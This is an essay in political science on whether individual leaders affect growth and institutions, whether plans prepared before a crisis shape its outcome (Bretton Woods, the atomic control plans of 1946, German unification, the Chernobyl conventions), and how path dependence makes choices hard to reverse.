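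Their main statistic, J, takes the squared change in growth at each death, divides it by the variance that ordinary fluctuations would produce, and averages the results. If leaders made no difference, J should be close to 1. It was 1.312, which means that the changes in growth varied about 31% more than expected. If successive leaders are no more alike than any two leaders picked at random, the size of the effect is:

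θ = √[(J − 1) × σ² / T]

- θ is the change in annual growth caused by a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality, which is roughly the gap between an average leader and a fairly good one.
- σ is the standard deviation of annual growth in these countries, about 0.060.
- T is the number of years in each comparison period, which is 5.

The estimated effect of leaders on growth is about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would make an economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise be. If successive leaders tend to resemble each other, the true effect is larger, because the method detects only the differences between them.

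The evidence is fairly strong but not overwhelming. If leaders had no effect, a result this large would turn up by chance 5.7% of the time on one of Jones and Olken's tests and 1.7% on the other. As a check, Jones and Olken pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, and found nothing unusual at those dates. They also found that growth did not predict when leaders died.

On average, growth did not change after a leader died, because some countries lost good leaders and others lost bad ones. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

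The effect was concentrated in autocracies. Among 29 autocrats, J was 1.621, which implies an effect of 2.1 percentage points a year. Among 22 democratic leaders, it was 1.000, the value expected by chance. Jones and Olken found a clear effect for autocrats without political parties and detected none for those with parties, although these groups contained only 9 and 15 leaders.

The result for democracies does not prove that their leaders are powerless. When a prime minister dies, the successor often comes from the same party and keeps the same ministers, so the two may have similar effects on growth. Jones and Olken also looked for changes in particular policies. Inflation changed after autocrats died, but they found no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade or armed conflict. Wars were too rare in the sample for the study to rule out an effect on conflict.

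Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions and found that few were statistically significant. This is compatible with Jones and Olken's result, because an effect can be detectable across 57 deaths but indistinguishable from noise in a single leader's record. But it calls for caution about examples such as Machel. Mozambique was also at war for most of his rule, and growth figures alone cannot show how much of the damage he caused.

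### Assassins who hit and missed

In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall about 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there. Bad weather had stopped him from flying back to Berlin, so he left early to catch a train. In *Hit or Miss?* (2007; final version 2009), Jones and Olken used this kind of luck to measure how leaders affect institutions and wars.

Jones and Olken searched newspaper archives for attempts to kill national leaders between 1875 and 2004, leaving out coups, and found 298, of which 59 succeeded. Their main comparison covers the 251 attempts in which the assassin fired a gun, set off a bomb or otherwise used a weapon. Such attempts are more common in autocracies and in wartime, but Jones and Olken assume that once one is under way, luck mostly decides whether the leader dies. If so, countries where the assassin failed show what would probably have happened in the other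 countries if their leaders had survived.

Guns killed the leader in about 30% of attempts and bombs in only 7%, so Jones and Olken adjusted for the type of weapon. They also compared eight characteristics of the countries and leaders before successful and failed attempts. Only population size differed by more than chance would readily explain.

| Outcome | Difference when the leader died |
|---|---|
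| Autocracy becomes a democracy, comparing the year before with the year after | 13 percentage points more likely |
| Later changes of leader in an autocracy follow legal rules, over 20 years | 19 percentage points more likely |
| A major war continues | 25 percentage points less likely (weak evidence) |
| A smaller conflict intensifies | 33 percentage points more likely (weak evidence) |
| A new war begins | No detectable difference |

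The death of a democratic leader had no detectable effect on institutions, but the death of an autocrat had an effect that lasted for some time. Ten years after an assassination attempt, a country whose autocrat had died was 19 percentage points more likely to be a democracy than one whose autocrat had survived. After twenty years, much of the difference on this measure had disappeared.

About three-quarters of attempts to kill an autocrat fail, and autocrats who survive may tighten their grip slightly, so the figures above do not mean that such attempts are a good way to bring about democracy. Jones and Olken's rougher estimates suggest that an attempt raises the chance of a democratic transition by only about 3 percentage points on average, counting both successes and failures.

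Besides replacing the leader, an assassination can frighten the successor, embolden the opposition or start a fight within the regime. Jones and Olken found that natural and accidental deaths changed institutions much less than assassinations did, and only in extreme autocracies. Part of the 13-point effect therefore probably comes from the way the leader died. Natural deaths may also have less effect because a regime with an ailing ruler has time to arrange the succession.

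### Whether leaders matter more in a juncture

Neither study tests whether leaders matter more during a juncture than at other times, because both measure leaders' average effect across calm and turbulent years. A direct test would compare the changes that followed leaders' deaths during crises with those that followed deaths in quiet times. With 57 deaths, few of them during a crisis, the comparison would be too imprecise to settle much.

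The difference between autocrats and democrats is the closest available evidence, and it fits the idea that leaders matter more when they are less constrained. But it compares countries whose constraints differ for long periods and which also differ in many other ways. Critical juncture theory predicts that leaders' influence rises and falls within one country as its constraints loosen and tighten again.

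A leader's death can also create both of the conditions that Soifer distinguishes. It puts someone else in charge of the choice, and it may remove the main obstacle to change. If an autocrat dies and democracy follows, the successor may have chosen it, or the dead ruler may have been the only obstacle to it. Jones and Olken's comparisons cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether circumstances choose the leader

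A sceptic can accept that countries do better under some leaders than others but deny that leaders are an independent cause. Jones and Olken trace this view to Karl Marx, who thought that leaders choose from options fixed by history, and to Leo Tolstoy, who regarded great men as labels for events they did not control. For example, Miguel de la Madrid became Mexico's president after his party had moved towards his views, so the party's shift could explain both his presidency and his policies.

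Capoccia and Kelemen accept that this objection would defeat their reading of January 1933 if organized interests could have imposed the same course on whoever held power. Turner looked for evidence of such control and concluded that the men involved "were free to make political decisions according to their own predilections". He had already studied large corporations, the most likely source of such control. As the Washington Examiner's *Hitler Could Have Been Stopped* recounts, one of his earlier books argued against the Marxist claim that they had paid for Hitler's rise.

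Leaders' deaths provide more general evidence that circumstances alone don't determine what leaders do. If they did, a successor who took over in the same circumstances should perform much like the leader who died, and growth should change no more than usual. In autocracies, it changed considerably more. Circumstances may limit who can become leader, but the possible leaders evidently still include people who would govern very differently.

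This reply does not rule out the possibility that a crisis favours a certain kind of successor, because chance determined only when these leaders left office, not who replaced them. It also doesn't work for democracies, where Jones and Olken found no leader effect. The sceptic is also right that an individual's power depends on circumstances. Hindenburg and the men around him could settle Germany's future in a few private meetings because parliament had stopped functioning years before.

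### Writing a plan for an unknown leader

People who draft a proposal years before a crisis seldom know who will be in office when it comes. If leaders differ as much as the autocrats in Jones and Olken's study, the same proposal could succeed under one leader and fail under another. This counts against the strong version of the preparation thesis, in which the crisis and the available proposals together determine the outcome. Schleicher had a plan for emergency rule in January 1933, and it failed because the president would not sign it.

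The weaker claim, that preparation improves a proposal's chances, still holds, but the size of the improvement depends on how well the proposal suits whoever takes power. Suppose five leaders are equally likely to take office. A plan written for one of them might have an 80% chance of adoption under that leader and 5% under each of the others, or 20% overall. A plan with a 30% chance under every leader is more likely to be adopted. But if the tailored plan's chosen leader has a 50% chance of taking office, that plan's overall chance rises to about 43%, higher than the other plan's 30%.

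Tailoring a plan to one person therefore makes sense only if planners can predict who will be in charge, and crises make that hard. A German official planning for 1933 in December 1932 would have had good reason not to expect Hitler to be in power. In a democracy, planners can partly avoid the problem by working with parties and ministries that will outlast any one leader. In an autocracy without parties, they may have no one to persuade but the ruler, whose death can undo years of work.

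A plan that suits every likely leader may be too vague to use. Planners could instead do the technical work, such as costings and legal drafting, once and attach it to several versions with different political aims. This takes more effort, and most of the versions will go unused, but the planners no longer have to predict who will read them.

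## Whether prepared proposals decide the outcome

Planners who write a version of their plan for each likely leader assume that whoever takes power in a crisis will be looking for a plan. Some political scientists think this assumption is safer during a critical juncture than at other times, because people are less sure what is good for them during a juncture. But the crisis may never come, the plan may not be ready, or the people in power may prefer something else. How much preparation helps depends on which of these obstacles is largest.

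### Why ideas may matter more in a juncture

In ordinary times banks, unions and exporters have a fair idea of which policies help them. Mark Blyth argues that they lose this knowledge in a severe crisis. In the slump of the early 1930s, for example, a manufacturer could not tell from its order book whether to support tariffs, public works or lower wages. In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of *Great Transformations*, Blyth (2012) writes that structures "do not come with an instruction sheet", so people rely on ideas to work out what their situation requires. His article *Structures Do Not Come with an Instruction Sheet* (2003) criticizes political scientists for treating interests as ready-made explanations.

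In Blyth's account, people use ideas to reduce their uncertainty, form coalitions, attack existing institutions, design new ones and eventually keep those stable. A drafted proposal helps mainly with the design. In the 1970s, business groups first had to persuade others to see their own interests in the same way, an alignment that Blyth, quoted by Capoccia, called "neither obvious nor structurally determined". If others don't accept a group's diagnosis of the problem, they may not see its finished bill as a solution.

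In John Hogan and David Doyle's framework, which Hogan later applied to Mexico, influential people must also unite behind one new idea before a policy's goals can change. A well-prepared proposal can give them something to agree on, but several may prevent agreement if each has enough support to block the others.

Hogan and Doyle took this requirement from Jeffrey Legro, who comes closest to making preparation a condition of change. In *Rethinking the World*, Legro asks why great powers occasionally overturn their foreign policies. He answers that it depends on what people expected of the old policy, what they experienced, and whether they had "ready replacement ideas". Expectations matter because, as Rosato (2006) explains in *Revolutionary Thinking*, failure discredits an orthodoxy only if the state was following it, as Germany was when it sought security through armed expansion. If a state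 fails after ignoring the orthodoxy, defenders of the old policy can blame the departure.

Legro's replacement ideas, however, are less precise than drafts. A government can turn from isolation to alliances without a treaty already drafted, and a historian who knows which idea won can nearly always find someone who held it earlier. Testing the preparation thesis requires more specific evidence about who had a usable text, when they had it, and what happened to the other texts.

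### The chance that a plan succeeds

The chance that a government adopts a plan in a given period is the product of three probabilities:

P(adoption) = P(opening) × P(readiness) × P(selection)

- P(opening) is the chance that a crisis loosens the constraints on the relevant institution.
- P(readiness) is the chance that, if it does, a usable text reaches the people deciding before they settle on something else.
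- P(selection) is the chance that they choose the text once it has reached them in time.

In a hypothetical case, suppose the chance of an opening is 30%, the chance of selection is 25%, and preparation raises the chance of readiness from 20% to 80%. Multiplying the three gives the chance of adoption, which rises from 1.5% to 6%. Preparation makes adoption four times as likely, but the plan still fails 94% of the time.

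The same numbers show how easily a historian could overrate preparation. If there are 200 groups, each with its own reform, and half of them prepare, then on average six of the prepared groups succeed and one or two of the others do. About 80% of the successful groups had prepared, so someone who studied only successes would think that preparation nearly decides the outcome, because the study would leave out the 94 groups that prepared and failed.

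The different readings of the preparation thesis imply different things about these probabilities. If the stock of proposals decides the outcome, selection depends mostly on preparation, and the best-prepared text should have a selection probability close to 1. If prepared ideas only limit the options, the probability of readiness is close to zero for anything nobody drafted beforehand, while politics determines which option is selected. The most modest claim, that preparation improves a plan's chances, requires only that preparation raise the product of the two probabilities.

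Preparation can also change the other two probabilities. Careful costings may reassure a finance minister and make selection more likely, but years of campaigning may tie a plan to one party and make the other party refuse it. A planner whose text is nearly ready gains little from more drafting. Raising readiness from 0.8 to 1 would lift the chance of adoption from 6% to 7.5%, while raising selection from 0.25 to 0.5 would lift it to 12%.

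A head start should matter most in short junctures. If the people deciding have three years, a group that starts drafting when the crisis begins might have a 0.7 chance of being ready. Its plan would then have a 5.25% chance of adoption, hardly less than the 6% for a group that started earlier. If the people deciding have only three weeks, a group that starts that late has almost no chance.

Four international cases from the twentieth century allow a rough test. In each, the relevant evidence is what people had drafted beforehand, what they improvised, which alternatives were still open and who made the choice.

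### Bretton Woods, 1941 to 1944

In July 1944, delegates from 44 nations met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed to create the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The monetary part of the agreement grew out of two drafts, one by John Maynard Keynes at the British Treasury and one by Harry Dexter White at the American Treasury. Both men began these plans for the peace in late 1941 or early 1942, more than two years after the war started and more than two years before the conference.

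The first talks about the postwar economy went badly. In the summer of 1941 Keynes went to Washington to negotiate the terms of Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime aid. The State Department wanted Britain to give up imperial preference, its system of lower tariffs within the empire. According to *The Political Origins of Bretton Woods* (Ikenberry 1993), Keynes objected to "an ironclad formula from the Nineteenth Century" and left without conceding. That autumn he moved away from the idea that Britain would have to bargain country by country and drafted a plan for an international institution.

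Keynes proposed a Clearing Union that would create a new currency, bancor, and provide $25 billion to $30 billion worth of it for settling trade imbalances. The Union would tax the excess reserves of countries with large surpluses, so that creditors as well as debtors had a reason to adjust. White proposed a much smaller fund, in which a creditor risked no more than its subscription. The United States expected to be the main creditor, and in September 1943 the British gave up unlimited liability for creditors. The final agreement created no new currency and relied on members' subscriptions, which also helped to set their votes. Britain won more freedom for countries to change their exchange rates.

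Both governments also had other options. American bankers favoured looser agreements tied to gold, and the economist John Williams proposed extending a 1936 stabilization pact. In Britain, some socialists wanted a closed trading bloc to protect full employment, and some imperialists wanted one to preserve the empire. Ikenberry thinks such a bloc would have been very costly for Britain and that American power adequately explains why the postwar economy was open. But American power does not explain why the United States, whose State Department wanted plain free trade, accepted an open system with safeguards for full employment.

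Ikenberry attributes this to a group of British and American economists who had drawn similar lessons from the 1930s. They moved the negotiations from trade, where the governments were deadlocked, to money, where the experts largely agreed. The resulting agreement appealed to free traders because it promised more trade, and to supporters of economic planning because it let governments manage their own economies.

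In *A World Economy Restored*, an earlier version of the argument, Ikenberry (1992) names two findings that would undermine it. The first is that political leaders already had well-developed ideas and hired experts who shared them. The second is that they would have reached roughly the same settlement without the experts. Some evidence supports the first. Henry Morgenthau, the treasury secretary, distrusted bankers and recruited specialists who believed in economic planning, and economists with more conventional plans had little access to the negotiations. Ikenberry's evidence against the second is that the peacemakers of 1919 had no comparable group of experts and produced no comparable settlement. But the Depression and the rise of American power came between 1919 and 1944, and they could also explain the difference.

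The political scientist John Odell, commenting on Ikenberry's chapter, notes that the main rivals to the Keynes and White plans had recently failed. Britain's return to gold in 1925 had brought misery, and the currency disorder of the 1930s had discredited floating exchange rates. Odell also notes that Keynes had set out his international ideas fairly clearly in April 1933. Two months later governments met in London for a world economic conference but reached no agreement. Much the same ideas were available in 1933 and 1944, as Friedman's programme was in 1964 and 1980, so their availability cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

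Bretton Woods is good evidence that prepared plans limit the options. Once the negotiators had the Keynes and White drafts, they worked almost entirely within them. But the choice between the two depended much more on who would be lending the money than on which was better prepared. Keynes's plan was at least as fully worked out as White's, and it lost on most of the points where they differed.

### The atomic plans of 1946

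By early 1946, Dean Acheson, who had discussed the Lend-Lease terms with Keynes in 1941, was in charge of preparing an American policy on the atomic bomb. The United Nations, with Soviet support, had just created a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. Acheson's committee asked a small board of consultants to draft a plan. David Lilienthal, head of a large public power authority, chaired the board, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. They finished the plan in about two months.

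The consultants first considered a ban on weapons, enforced by inspectors, but decided that it could not work. If countries could own uranium mines and enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to judge what each country intended to do with them. The consultants therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority, rather than national governments, control uranium and thorium and run the plants that could produce material for bombs. Any such plant run by a national government would then be a warning sign, whatever the government claimed. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and facilities of their own.

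The text was carefully prepared and ready in time, but President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch, rather than the consultants, to present it to the United Nations. Baruch insisted on changes. In the version he presented in June 1946, violators would face certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

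Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and discuss controls afterwards. The Soviet Union objected to giving up the veto and to letting a foreign authority own and inspect its industry. In December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

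Baruch's terms on the veto certainly made the plan easier to refuse, but the consultants' original text would probably have failed as well, perhaps with less bitterness. The Soviet government also rejected international ownership and inspection, which were the core of the consultants' plan. In August 1945, before the consultants had met, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

If so, someone who believes that the available proposals determine the outcome could reply that there was no opening, so the case is not a fair test. This is partly right. But the governments had agreed to set up a commission in a field where no old institution stood in the way, and both superpowers put forward serious proposals. That is about as much of an opening as anyone could have recognized at the time. If only cases that ended in agreement count as openings, the preparation thesis cannot be refuted.

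In August 1946 Truman signed an act that put atomic energy under a civilian commission and sharply restricted the sharing of atomic secrets, even with allies. The bomb had opened both domestic and international institutions to change, but the United States could settle only the domestic ones without Soviet consent. Drafting a plan for international control did not give the Americans a way to obtain that consent. The main thing they could have offered was an earlier end to their atomic monopoly, and Baruch was unwilling to offer it.

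### German unification and NATO, 1989 and 1990

When the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, nobody had an up-to-date plan for uniting Germany. A West German research council had studied how to merge the two economies, but the government dissolved it in 1975. Less than eleven months after the Wall opened, East Germany had become part of West Germany, the European Community and NATO.

Mary Elise Sarotte's history *1989* (2009) describes four competing models for the new order. Soviet leaders first hoped to restore the powers that the four victors of 1945 had held over Germany. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, proposed a confederation of two German states in late November, in a speech his aides had put together in a few days. Mikhail Gorbachev hoped for new institutions for the whole of Europe, and East German dissidents hoped for a reformed state of their own. The winning model extended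 existing western institutions to the east. Sarotte calls it "prefab", after buildings assembled from parts made in advance.

Sarotte credits the prefabricated model's success largely to speed. Thousands of East Germans were leaving for the West every week, the East German economy was failing, and Kohl feared that Gorbachev might lose power. A new European security system would have taken years to negotiate, while NATO already had a treaty, a headquarters and armies. Kohl's fear was reasonable, since Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, less than a year after unification.

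Some of the prefabricated parts were texts written for German unification. West Germany's constitution of 1949 included Article 23, which let other parts of Germany join and which the Saarland had used in 1957. It also included Article 146, under which the German people could replace the constitution with a new one. Both articles dated from 1949 and provided for unification, so preparation cannot explain the choice between them. In March 1990 East Germans gave a large victory to the parties allied with Kohl, which preferred the quicker route through Article 23.

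Those who wanted a new beginning also prepared a text. In December 1989, the Round Table, where East German dissidents negotiated with the old regime, set up a group to write a new constitution for East Germany. The group finished its draft in April 1990, after the election, and the new parliament did not take it up. An earlier draft might have received more attention, but parliament probably still would not have adopted it, because most members wanted to join West Germany.

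The terms on NATO were largely improvised. In February 1990 James Baker, the American secretary of state, raised with Gorbachev the idea that NATO might not move eastward if a united Germany stayed in it. The White House soon preferred to have all of Germany in NATO but give the east a special military status. The final treaty kept foreign troops and nuclear weapons out of the former East Germany. West Germany also agreed to limit the size of its army and to pay billions of marks towards the departure of Soviet soldiers.

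Gorbachev could have refused, since he had several hundred thousand soldiers in East Germany and legal rights left over from 1945. He gave way in stages between May and July 1990, partly because he badly needed money. The western side learned during the negotiations what he would accept, whereas in 1946 the Americans arrived with terms that Baruch was reluctant to change.

The case supports the view that governments in a hurry choose from what already exists. But what existed was mostly working organizations, which were closer to an inheritance than to a prepared proposal. NATO's founders in 1949 were organizing a defence against the Soviet Union and were not drafting a settlement for its retreat. Article 23 can count as a ready-made plan, but the rest of the structure that made joining attractive cannot.

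### The conventions after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout. By the end of September governments had adopted two treaties at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body for nuclear energy. The Convention on Early Notification requires a country to tell others quickly about an accident whose radiation could cross a border and affect their safety. The Convention on Assistance sets out how countries ask for and provide help.

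Five months is very fast for a treaty, and government experts wrote the texts in about four weeks that summer. They had a great deal to work from. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, the IAEA had brought experts together to write non-binding guidelines on emergency assistance, published in 1984, and on reporting accidents and exchanging information, published in 1985. The drafters in 1986 turned much of the guidelines' content into obligations, somewhat as Nicola Catalano had adapted Italian procedure for Article 177.

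They still had to settle points that the guidelines had left open. Some governments wanted the duty to report accidents to cover nuclear weapons, but those with such weapons did not. The compromise made reporting weapons accidents voluntary, and the five recognized nuclear powers declared that they would report them.

It is hard to say how much difference the guidelines made. Nine days after the explosion, the leaders of the seven largest western economies had called for a convention on reporting accidents, and in May Gorbachev proposed an early warning system. With support from both sides of the Cold War, governments would probably have agreed on something similar without the guidelines. Agreement might have taken a year instead of five months, and some governments might have lost interest by then.

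Since the 1970s the IAEA had also been writing detailed safety codes on where to build nuclear plants and how to design and run them. These codes were at least as thoroughly prepared as the guidelines and dealt more directly with what had gone wrong at Chernobyl, but governments did not make them binding in 1986. Governments adopted a Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994, and it set out general duties and reviews by other countries but left the detailed codes as recommendations.

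Both sets of texts were well prepared, the same institution backed them, and the same accident made them relevant, so the different results are probably explained by how much each set required of governments. A duty to report accidents requires almost nothing of a government until it has one. Binding safety standards could have forced it to rebuild or close power stations, so governments were likely to accept only the reporting duty.

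Chernobyl offers only partial support for preparing proposals in advance. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) cites it among crises that led to international rules, and recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks for a future crisis involving AI. The paper also acknowledges that past crises have not reliably produced good governance. The 1986 treaties show that such frameworks can save time, but governments may still leave a prepared framework unused if it requires concessions they do not want to make, as happened with the safety codes.

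### What the cases have in common

| Case | Drafted beforehand | Improvised | Live alternatives | Who chose | Bearing on the preparation thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bretton Woods, 1941–1944 | Keynes and White plans | Compromises on credit and exchange rates | Trading blocs; looser agreements tied to gold | British and American treasuries, subject to their legislatures | Prepared plans limited the options |
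| Atomic control, 1946 | Acheson–Lilienthal plan | Baruch's terms on punishment and the veto | Soviet ban on weapons; no agreement | The United States made the offer and the Soviet Union could refuse | Counts against the claim that the best-prepared plan wins |
| Germany and NATO, 1989–1990 | Articles 23 and 146, but no current plan for unification | Military status of the east; payments to Moscow | Confederation; new constitution; pan-European security system | East German voters, Kohl, Bush and Gorbachev | Existing institutions limited the options more than drafts did |
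| Chernobyl conventions, 1986 | IAEA guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Treatment of weapons accidents | Binding safety standards; slower negotiations | Governments in the IAEA | Preparation probably improved the chances of quick adoption |

None of the four cases supports the claim that the stock of prepared proposals decides the outcome. In each, at least one well-prepared text lost: Keynes's Clearing Union, the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, Article 146 and the safety codes. The claim could still hold if the winning text were always better prepared than its rivals, but that was not true of the two articles of the German constitution.

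The evidence better supports the claim that prepared ideas limit the options. The final texts of 1944 and 1986 came mostly from existing drafts, and German unification used existing institutions. But negotiators also invented terms that nobody had prepared, and some of these were essential. Moscow might not have accepted a united Germany in NATO without the payments and the special status for eastern Germany. The strict version of the claim, that every part of the result comes from prepared ideas, is therefore also wrong. The claim holds better for the basic design of an institution than for the concessions that get others to accept it.

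The cases are all compatible with the modest claim that preparation improves a plan's chances, but only Chernobyl offers much direct evidence for it. The drafters there had only weeks, but they had usable texts from the year before. At Bretton Woods, governments had enough time to write plans from scratch, so prewar drafts would have helped less. These two cases fit the expectation that a head start matters most when the juncture is short. The German case fits it only loosely, because the texts and organizations that saved time there were decades old.

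The prepared plans that succeeded had the support, or at least the consent, of whoever could have stopped them. White's limits on American lending made his plan easier for Congress to accept. West Germany paid for Soviet consent, and the conventions of 1986 imposed few obligations on anyone. Baruch could not compel the Soviet Union to accept his plan, and he had no offer that it wanted. Planners usually focus on the design, but these cases suggest that they should also work out beforehand what to offer the people who can block it.

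### Limits of the evidence

Four famous cases cannot establish how often preparation succeeds, because three ended in an agreement and people remember the fourth for its high stakes. The invented example of 200 groups shows how misleading such a selection can be.

A fair test also needs comparison cases without prepared proposals, and these four include none. All four concern treaties and alliances among states, in which a major power can block an agreement by staying out. In a national parliament, a government with a majority can pass its plan despite opposition, so preparation may well have more effect there.

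The cases are also not independent. The men who planned for atomic control in 1946 had just seen expert drafting succeed at Bretton Woods, and Acheson had taken part in both efforts. The result also depends on the starting date chosen for each juncture. The plans Keynes and White wrote count as preparation if the Bretton Woods juncture began with the conference in July 1944, but as quick work during a crisis if it began in 1939.

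A better test would follow every serious proposal in one field of policy, including those that nobody adopted. Odell makes a start on this for international money after 1944. Governments adopted several expert plans, such as the European Monetary System and the 1988 capital standards for banks, but not others, including target zones for exchange rates and, for many years, the floating rates that Friedman had advocated early and almost alone. Since all of these plans were available in writing, preparation alone cannot explain why some succeeded. Odell only speculates about the reasons. One of his suggestions is that a plan does best soon after an experience that discredits its rivals. The adoption of floating rates fits this, because the major currencies began to float in 1973, after the fixed exchange rates agreed at Bretton Woods had broken down.

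## How a choice becomes hard to reverse

The Bretton Woods conference produced both a system of fixed exchange rates, which lasted less than thirty years, and the International Monetary Fund, which still exists. Being adopted in a crisis therefore does not determine how long an arrangement will last, so critical juncture theory also has to explain why some choices endure.

The political scientist Margaret Levi compares a country to someone climbing a tree. The climber can turn back or climb across to another branch, but she tends to follow the one she started on. Pierson (2000) quotes this comparison in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* and explains it by increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive than the alternatives. Some scholars use "path dependence" for any case in which earlier events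 affect later ones, but Pierson thinks this broad definition amounts to little more than the claim that history matters.

### Costs, skills, coordination and expectations

Brian Arthur found four sources of increasing returns in markets for new technology: set-up costs, learning, coordination and adaptive expectations. The economist Douglass North argued that all four also apply to institutions.

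Set-up costs favour whatever already exists, because people who have paid to build an organization would have to pay again to replace it. A new party needs members, branches, donors and a familiar name before it can win much. Once it has them, it can outlast the quarrel that created it, which helps explain, in Pierson's account, the stable party systems that Lipset and Rokkan described. Pierson also reports Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations. She found 58 that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least fifty years. But Skocpol counted only associations that had grown very large, so her figures do not show how many small ones formed and then folded.

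Learning has a similar effect because people get better at working under the rules they have. North remarked that if institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. British parties have spent generations learning to win elections in which the candidate with the most votes in each district takes the seat. They send their money and volunteers to the few districts that might change hands. Much of this skill would be worthless under proportional representation, so a party manager has a reason to oppose switching to it even if he thinks it fairer.

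Coordination can make a choice hard to reverse when people gain by doing what others do. The economic history article *Path Dependence* uses the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. New railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected with, even when their engineers preferred another. Established railways were reluctant to convert unless their neighbours did too.

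A government can sometimes break this kind of lock-in by ordering everyone to switch at once. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, and 83% of voters in a 1955 referendum chose to keep doing so. Parliament changed the rule anyway, and the whole country switched on a single morning. Pierson makes the same point about Britain's adoption of metric units, though he thinks such changes are feasible mainly when switching itself is easy and the difficulty is getting everyone to do it together. The need to coordinate is therefore a fairly weak source of lock-in within one country, but a stronger one between countries, where no government can order everyone to switch.

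Adaptive expectations are beliefs about what others will do that come true because people act on them. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argues that shared experience gives people compatible expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone directing them. In the 1992 US presidential election, Ross Perot won 19% of the popular vote but no electoral votes. Voters and donors learn from results like his that supporting a third party is a waste, so they withhold support and third parties keep losing. But expectations can change quickly. In the autumn of 1989, many East Germans stopped believing that their government would shoot at demonstrators, and the ruling party lost control of the country within two months.

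The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that people often get stuck with a bad option they could have avoided. They argue that if a technology is worse today but will be better in ten years, investors can profit by backing it now. Pierson accepts much of this for firms choosing between products. However, investors can't profit from a better constitution in the same way, because nobody can patent it or sell shares in it. Politicians facing an election also have little reason to accept a loss today for a benefit that will come when someone else is in office. Pierson quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 declined to spend political capital on the long-term finances of Social Security, the public pension system, because they were "some other guy's problem".

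Stockman's remark is less damning than it looks, because short time horizons delayed reform only until the consequences of doing nothing were near. Congress raised payroll taxes and the future retirement age in 1983 because Social Security was months from being unable to pay full benefits.

### Power and veto rules

Pierson adds a source of increasing returns that Arthur and North did not discuss. People in authority can rewrite rules in their own favour, and each success makes the next one easier. In 1896 Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters. Two years later a new state constitution required voters to prove that they could read or owned property, but exempted men who could vote at the start of 1867 and their sons and grandsons, nearly all of whom were white. By 1904 about 1,300 black voters were still registered. Black Louisianans could no longer vote out the legislators who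 kept these rules, and Congress did not suspend literacy tests in the state until 1965.

Pierson, drawing on work by John Gaventa, argues that inequality of this kind also becomes harder to see. People stop contesting decisions when they expect to lose, so those in charge no longer need to use force or even argue. A historian who studied only the years without open conflict might mistake the lack of opposition for consent.

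A veto rule lets a minority, or even a single member, block change. The European Union requires unanimity for some decisions, and amending the US Constitution requires large majorities in Congress and among the states. In 1969 the House of Representatives voted 338 to 70 to replace the electoral college with a national popular vote for president. Opponents in the Senate filibustered the amendment in 1970, and its supporters could not get the two-thirds vote needed to end debate.

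Designers often create such obstacles on purpose. The political scientist Terry Moe points out that politicians expect their rivals to take office eventually, so they build agencies "that even they cannot control" to keep those rivals from controlling them.

Veto rules can make a choice hard to reverse without increasing returns. A unanimity requirement is as strict on its first day as it is fifty years later, so it can produce lock-in without path dependence in the strict sense, in which switching becomes progressively harder. The two often work together. A veto can protect a new arrangement while few people have adapted to it, and by the time the veto's defenders lose interest, others may have built careers and businesses around the arrangement. A veto clause is also the easiest protection for a drafter to add, since it takes one sentence while the other sources of lock-in take years to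 develop. But it protects the drafter's mistakes equally well, and it preserves only the text, which officials may apply in new ways.

### The Pólya urn

Pierson illustrates increasing returns with a game of chance, the Pólya urn. A very large urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A player draws a ball without looking, returns it, and adds another ball of the same colour, repeating this until the urn is full.

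The chance of drawing red twice at the start is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, because after one red draw the urn holds two red balls and one blue. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. However long the game continues, every possible number of red draws is equally likely. The share of red can therefore settle anywhere between almost none and almost all. In any one game it soon stops moving much, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. Early luck doesn't cancel out, as it would in a long series of coin tosses, because each draw changes the odds of later draws.

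Now start with three red balls and one blue. The probability that red's long-run share ends up below some fraction x is:

P(share < x) = x³

For x = 1/2 this gives 1/8, so red ends in the majority with probability 7/8. A prepared proposal might have a similar advantage if a few officials already know the text when a crisis begins and have told their colleagues about it. This head start would make the proposal much more likely to be adopted, but wouldn't guarantee it.

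The same head start helps much less later. If someone adds two red balls when the urn already holds fifty of each colour, red's chance of ending in the majority rises from 50% to only about 58%. A group that presents its plan after others have adapted to a rival plan is in roughly this position.

In the urn, both colours usually survive in sizeable numbers, but in politics one option often wins outright. Pierson concedes that the urn is a special case and that models with only two possible endings probably fit many social processes better. One colour does win outright if the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. With three red balls and one blue, the first draw is then red nine times in ten, and eventually every new ball is the same colour.

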